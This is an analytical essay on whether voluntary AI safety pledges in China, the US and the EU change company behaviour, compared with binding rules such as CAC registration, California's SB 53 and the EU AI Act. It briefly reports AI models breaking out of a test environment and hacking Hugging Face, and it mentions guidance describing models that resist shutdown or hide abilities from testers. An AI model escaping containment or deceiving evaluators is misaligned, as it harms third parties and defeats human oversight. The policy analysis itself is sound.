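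The AIIA pledge doesn't mention labels or watermarks, which have a separate commitment in the White House text, probably because Chinese companies already had to use them. Chinese companies were under the stricter obligation on this point, but anyone who compared only the pledges would conclude that American companies had promised more.

The ethics measures of April 2026 are the newest example of this overlap. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. An institution can send its reviews to an outside centre, but the same centre can't carry out both reviews of one project.

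| AIIA commitment | What binding rules already cover | What rests mainly on the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | Ethics committees and project reviews | Risk baselines, safeguards for open-source models |
| Testing before release | Security assessment of services that can influence opinion | Red-teaming of other models, retesting after updates |
| Data security | Disclosure of training datasets to CAC, privacy duties | Specific defences against poisoned training data |
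| Infrastructure security | General cybersecurity duties | Regular simulated break-ins on AI systems |
| Transparency | Public register entries, some rights to an explanation | Publishing safety measures and a model's limits |
| Frontier safety research | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The boundaries in this table are rough. For example, a general duty to keep a network secure may well lead a company to run simulated break-ins, even if no AI rule requires them. But it is fairly clear that the law covers the promises about content, data and public services most fully, and hardly covers the promise to study uncontrollable agents.

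CAC has shown that it can punish companies that displease it. In late 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, said in an interview that his news app Toutiao shouldn't try to teach its users any values. State media attacked the app for much of the following year. In December 2017 CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its feed of social news with one promoting the party's message. In April 2018 CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang apologised in public and promised to do better.

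Companies have also changed their products in response to less dramatic rules. An engineering manager at a big food-delivery platform told Sheehan in 2022 that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority around the time of the new worker protections. The platform Meituan wrote in its public registration that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and gives the rider the longest. This is the company's own description, and riders' working conditions still seem harsh, but it is more specific than anything the public has learned from the AIIA signatories' reports to CAICT.

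### Guidance on severe risks

Chinese officials now write about severe AI risks in some detail, but mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in September 2026 under CAC's guidance. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also warns that AI may start improving itself in ways people can't predict or control.

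The framework's stated aim is to build a consensus on how to deal with such risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous edition was not a binding regulatory document, though it might give an early look at future standards and perhaps regulations. The same seems true of this edition. On catastrophic risks, the text calls for research into principles that everyone could agree on, which suggests that the drafters don't think such principles exist yet.

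Officials have at least explained how checking might work. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, a researcher at a government institute describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and spot checks by regulators. The AIIA pledge includes only self-assessment. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says China urgently needs regular professional testing to check models' safety guardrails and detect tampering with their training data or open-source components. All 17 original signatories had promised nearly two years earlier to test their models and watch for tampering with training data. Wang's statement suggests that the pledge did not make such testing regular practice.

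A national AI law could turn some of this guidance into duties, but one doesn't look close to passing. The government announced plans for a law in June 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Scholars have written three drafts of their own. Two of them, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, run to about 30 pages each and include special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. The third, which law scholars at Nanjing University released in April 2026, is a 13-page statement of principles that leaves the details to later regulations.

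That same month, state media published two articles opposing a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". In mid-October Concordia AI was still writing about experts' drafts. For now the government prefers to add provisions on AI to existing laws, and these can be weak. For example, the clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

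A faster route would be to change what companies must test before they register. Ng pointed out in 2024 that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could add a test for that risk to the existing self-assessment. CAC could do this without a new law. By September 2026 it was publicly drawing attention to biological risks and loss of control, so such a change is less hypothetical than it was in 2024.

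### Is a Chinese pledge really an order?

Some people think that "voluntary" means little when a Chinese ministry's think tank asks companies to sign a pledge. Toutiao's experience supports this view. Zhang promised to bring its algorithms into line with national values only after CAC had ordered app stores to block downloads of the app, so his promise was not a free choice. The cloud arm of ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, later signed the AIIA pledge.

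But orders from the Chinese state tend to look different from this pledge. The energy-saving programme of 2006 set a numerical target for each company, while the AIIA pledge has no numbers. Moonshot, one of the country's leading developers, was not on CAICT's list of signatories in 2025 and has continued to release powerful models. Companies also sign so many of these documents that they probably don't treat each one as an order. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Internet Society of China released a pact on mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones) along with its pledge on AI agents and personal data. Tencent and Baidu signed both.

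The opposite view is that the pledge is weak because the state wants AI to grow quickly and because MIIT doesn't have CAC's powers. There is good evidence for the first reason. In Framework 3.0, promoting AI innovation is the first priority. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA, the network behind the revised pledge, lets China take part in international talks on AI safety without imposing binding requirements that might hold back its developers. They attribute this to the leadership's immediate concern with economic growth.

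The government wants growth, but it still restricts AI where it sees a problem. CAC's rules on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, are an example. The final version was gentler on companies than the draft. For instance, a person no longer has to take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal, as long as the company intervenes in another suitable way. But the final rules also completely ban virtual partners for minors, which the draft had not done. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, goes further and argues that the AI race is a decade-long contest. On that view, tighter regulation and a willingness to slow down model releases fit the country's economic aims.

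The point about MIIT is only partly convincing. CAC does run the register and can hold up a public chatbot, and nothing in the AIIA pledge lets CAICT do the same. But MIIT co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it led the work on the ethics measures. AIIA also works outside MIIT's area, since in 2019 CAC gave it the job of studying online content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that CAC had been in no hurry to write new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's guidance. Both CAC and MIIT use soft methods when they haven't decided what to require.

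That last point probably matters more than the division of powers. Chinese companies respond quickly when officials make a specific demand and can check whether it has been met, such as a filtered answer, a label or a report by 15 March. On severe risks, officials have so far made few demands that a company could clearly fail to meet. State backing may therefore be very effective at getting companies to sign and report, but add much less to the promises that matter most for catastrophic risks. If CAC began to require tests for those risks, companies would very likely run them, but they would be complying with a regulator rather than keeping a voluntary pledge.

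### Why the pledge can't take credit for the law

Suppose two Chinese developers are about to launch public chatbots, and only one has signed the AIIA pledge. Each spends six weeks testing its model for forbidden content because it expects trouble with registration otherwise. The signatory has kept its promise to test before release, but the other company did the same testing without making that promise, so the pledge had no effect on the testing.

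Now suppose the signatory spends a seventh week checking whether its model would help someone make a chemical weapon, and the other company doesn't. No rule requires this test, so the pledge might explain the extra week, but the signatory may also have been the more careful company before it signed.

Expected laws cause a similar problem. Companies can get some idea from AIIA's pledges and certificates of which rules may be coming, and a sensible company might prepare early. The pledge would then seem to have changed the company's behaviour, when the company was responding to the law it expected. In that case the pledge helped only by informing companies about possible rules, and companies that learned about those rules without signing should have prepared too.

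The law can also hide an effect of the pledge. A signatory that set up a committee in January 2025 to review risky projects would have done so 15 months before MIIT and its partners issued the ethics measures. Once every company has to have such a committee, a comparison of signatories with other companies will show no difference. Researchers could detect the signatory's earlier start only if they knew when each committee began work.

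The pledge's effect should therefore be easiest to see where the law doesn't already require safety measures. CAC's registration rules mainly concern services that can influence the public, so a company's precautions for a model it sells only to factories or banks would be more informative than those for its chatbot. Safeguards on models whose weights a company publishes, and tests of whether an agent can escape human control, would also be informative. If signatories took such precautions more often than similar companies that hadn't signed, and had started soon after December 2024, it would be reasonable to credit the pledge.

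## What happens when a Western pledge is broken

A company that breaks the 2023 White House pledge or the Seoul pledge faces no penalty under the pledge, but it may still have broken a law. Consumer-protection laws prohibit companies from misleading the public, and California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to manage severe risks much as the Seoul signatories promised to. The table lists the arrangements from weakest to strongest.

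| Arrangement | Who checks | Against what standard | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | The company's own controls | None |
| US law on deceptive statements | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Whether the company misled the public | Court orders, and fines in some cases |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State attorney general | The company's own published framework, plus reporting duties | $1 million per violation |
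| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general and a new state office | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Duties in the Act, which a company can meet by following a code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The "morally binding" accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that a company with frontier models should have:

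1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

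Banks check their own risk controls in a similar way, and no Western pledge before the accord was as specific about who inside a company does the checking. But nothing happens to a company that ignores the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

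The companies also did much to shape the terms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then circulated a draft, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped him gather support. The companies already took some of the steps or had already promised to. Anthropic, for example, had committed to outside reviews of its safety policy well before the accord, so if it hires an outside reviewer this winter, the accord won't deserve much credit.

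The September text had no dates, but the signatories agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The companies only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

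The order of these dates is odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. The companies will also write those standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear what makes an auditor independent, whether the public will see the findings, and whether a company may keep releasing models while it fixes a problem an auditor finds.

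Unlike the 2023 pledge, the accord has a group of officials assigned to follow it up. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and seven weeks later the companies had accepted deadlines that they hadn't accepted in September. This is consistent with companies doing more while officials keep watching. But companies can easily agree to a date, so the evidence will be much better once the deadlines have passed.

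Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledge and the Seoul pledge.

Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. Google and Meta, which signed the accord, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the American and Chinese governments. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. These terms make the Paris Call weaker on paper than the accord. A company can skip outside testing of a new model without breaking its pledge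 if it decides the testing isn't appropriate.

### When a broken promise is a false statement

American consumer law can apply to a company's voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

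In 2011, for example, the FTC alleged that Facebook had falsely promised users that they could keep their information private. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but it had to accept an order governing its future conduct. In 2019, after concluding that Facebook had violated the order, the FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty.

The same reasoning could apply to only some of the promises in an AI pledge. If a company tells customers that independent experts test every new model, and no expert has seen the latest one, it has made a false statement of fact. If it promised to "prioritize" research on bias and spent very little, a prosecutor would struggle to identify a false statement. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep pledges vague. The law is also of little use against a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

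No regulator appears to have brought a deception case over a breach of the White House or Seoul pledge itself. Existing cases concern broader assurances that a product was safe. Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General is suing under the state's deceptive trade practices law, and accuses them of putting speed ahead of safety while "falsely assuring users it was safe", and of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. Eight more states sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT users, such as suicide and the collection of children's data, which the Seoul pledge barely covers.

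California's lawsuit is closer to the subject of the pledges. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river.

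OpenAI may defeat these allegations. But it promised careful testing in both pledges, so a court may have to decide whether its public assurances about safety were true. What managers knew at the time could matter a lot. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

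It is less clear what the federal government will do. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force.

Private lawsuits add to the risk. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face hack, brought under California's computer-fraud law, that doesn't depend on any promise. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by pointing out that its models acted on their own. A company that sells shares to the public also has to avoid misleading its investors. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

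### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets the state enforce a company's own safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people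 are in imminent danger. It may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

Another clause addresses the weakness of consumer law. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or about whether it is following its framework. The clause does not require proof that a consumer relied on the statement, but the company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

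The law leaves the content of the framework to the company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with Singer and others, explains this as a response to uncertainty. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The hope is that the evidence will lead to better rules later. (Two of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

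SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul pledge had a similar loophole. The law therefore makes breaking a promise riskier, but companies can still easily change what they promised.

The best-documented complaint so far came in September 2026 from the Midas Project, the watchdog that tracked the Seoul frameworks. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three on each of four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of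 control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That answer is reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI had publicly given Astra its highest rating. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers privately, but Forlini reports that the company had committed to publishing its risk assessments.

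Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog's complaint has no legal force by itself, and no penalty under the law appears to have been made public. If the state proved all three violations and won the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Basu writes that the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion that month, which is at least 10,000 times as much. The fine alone would not persuade a company of that size to delay a model, but the embarrassment of losing the case might, or the prospect that a loss would help people suing the company for other reasons.

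The complaint also shows the effect of writing one framework for the regulator and keeping a company's better-known safety policy separate, as Anthropic has also done. Breaking the voluntary policy is then not automatically a breach of SB 53, although the ban on misleading statements may still apply to what the company tells the public about that policy.

The July hack exposed a different gap. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and a model that breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen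 SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

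The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was closer to the Seoul promise to stop than anything else in these state laws, but negotiators removed it.

Illinois followed in 2026 with an act that Ziosi counts, with New York's, among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

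### Europe's voluntary code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe has had to document it and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce severe risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must do so another way.

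The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the initial list.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework, sets the levels of risk it will accept, and gives the regulator a report on each covered model before launch. The code is also more specific about incidents than California's law is. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and ten days to report a death. An incident like the Hugging Face hack looks much closer to the code's definition of a reportable incident than to California's.

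The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. For the first year it could not fine anyone, and it told signatories it would treat those who hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or send independent experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

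The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum fine would be nearly $5 billion, roughly 5,000 times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Meta faces this fine although it never signed the code, and a signatory that leaves the code can still be fined too. Under the decision rule, the EU has added a real chance of detection and a sanction large enough to outweigh a month's lost sales, provided the Commission is willing to use its powers. Those powers are only a few months old, so companies can't yet know how willing it is.

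### Do pledges delay laws or draft them?

Critics argue that pledges delay regulation. If the public thinks companies are already policing themselves, politicians have less reason to force them to, much as the promise of recycled packaging reduced support for a ban on plastic. The reaction to the 2026 accord gives this view some support. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he thought little more was needed. Trump had promised that same day never to "stifle" the technology.

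The opposing argument is that a pledge lets governments and companies try out rules before anyone has to obey them, and that legislators can then copy the parts that work. The accord includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, stressed that it was only a start.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a good test of the second argument because it came just over three months after a pledge. The White House said the order built on the companies' commitments, which included a vague promise to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments. The order made part of this promise a legal duty by requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government their red-teaming results.

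Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, so it was never as secure as an act of Congress. If the pledge and the order made Congress feel it could wait, they delayed a more durable law. But Congress was already divided on AI and has remained so since. Duball quotes Speaker Mike Johnson describing consensus as "elusive".

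Part of the federal order survived in California law. SB 53 uses the order's figure of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, even though the order was no longer in force when the law passed.

SB 53 is better evidence for the drafting argument, since it makes much of the Seoul pledge compulsory for large developers. Companies that had already written frameworks would have found it awkward to argue that the duty was impossible to meet. Still, the law came 26 months after the first White House pledge, and a stricter one could have come sooner. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and exposed developers to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use, so the veto isn't good evidence that the pledges caused the delay.

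Lobbying is a more obvious cause of what happened next. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against it. New York's bill lost its ban on dangerous releases in a similar way. In both states, the provisions that survived were close to what the leading companies had already promised or done, and most of those that would have required much more disappeared.

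This suggests a third possibility, which fits the American record better than either argument. Pledges help get a law written, but they also make it likely that the law will require little more than the pledge did. The European Union started writing its AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges existed, and went further. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Europe also has fewer leading AI companies to lobby against its laws and generally regulates technology more strictly.

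The delay argument could still prove right about the 2026 accord. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposal to override state laws on AI risks (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). If Congress passes such a measure without a federal safety law to replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, American developers would be left with the accord and the older laws on fraud and nuisance. A voluntary pledge would then have replaced existing binding rules, which would be worse than a delay.
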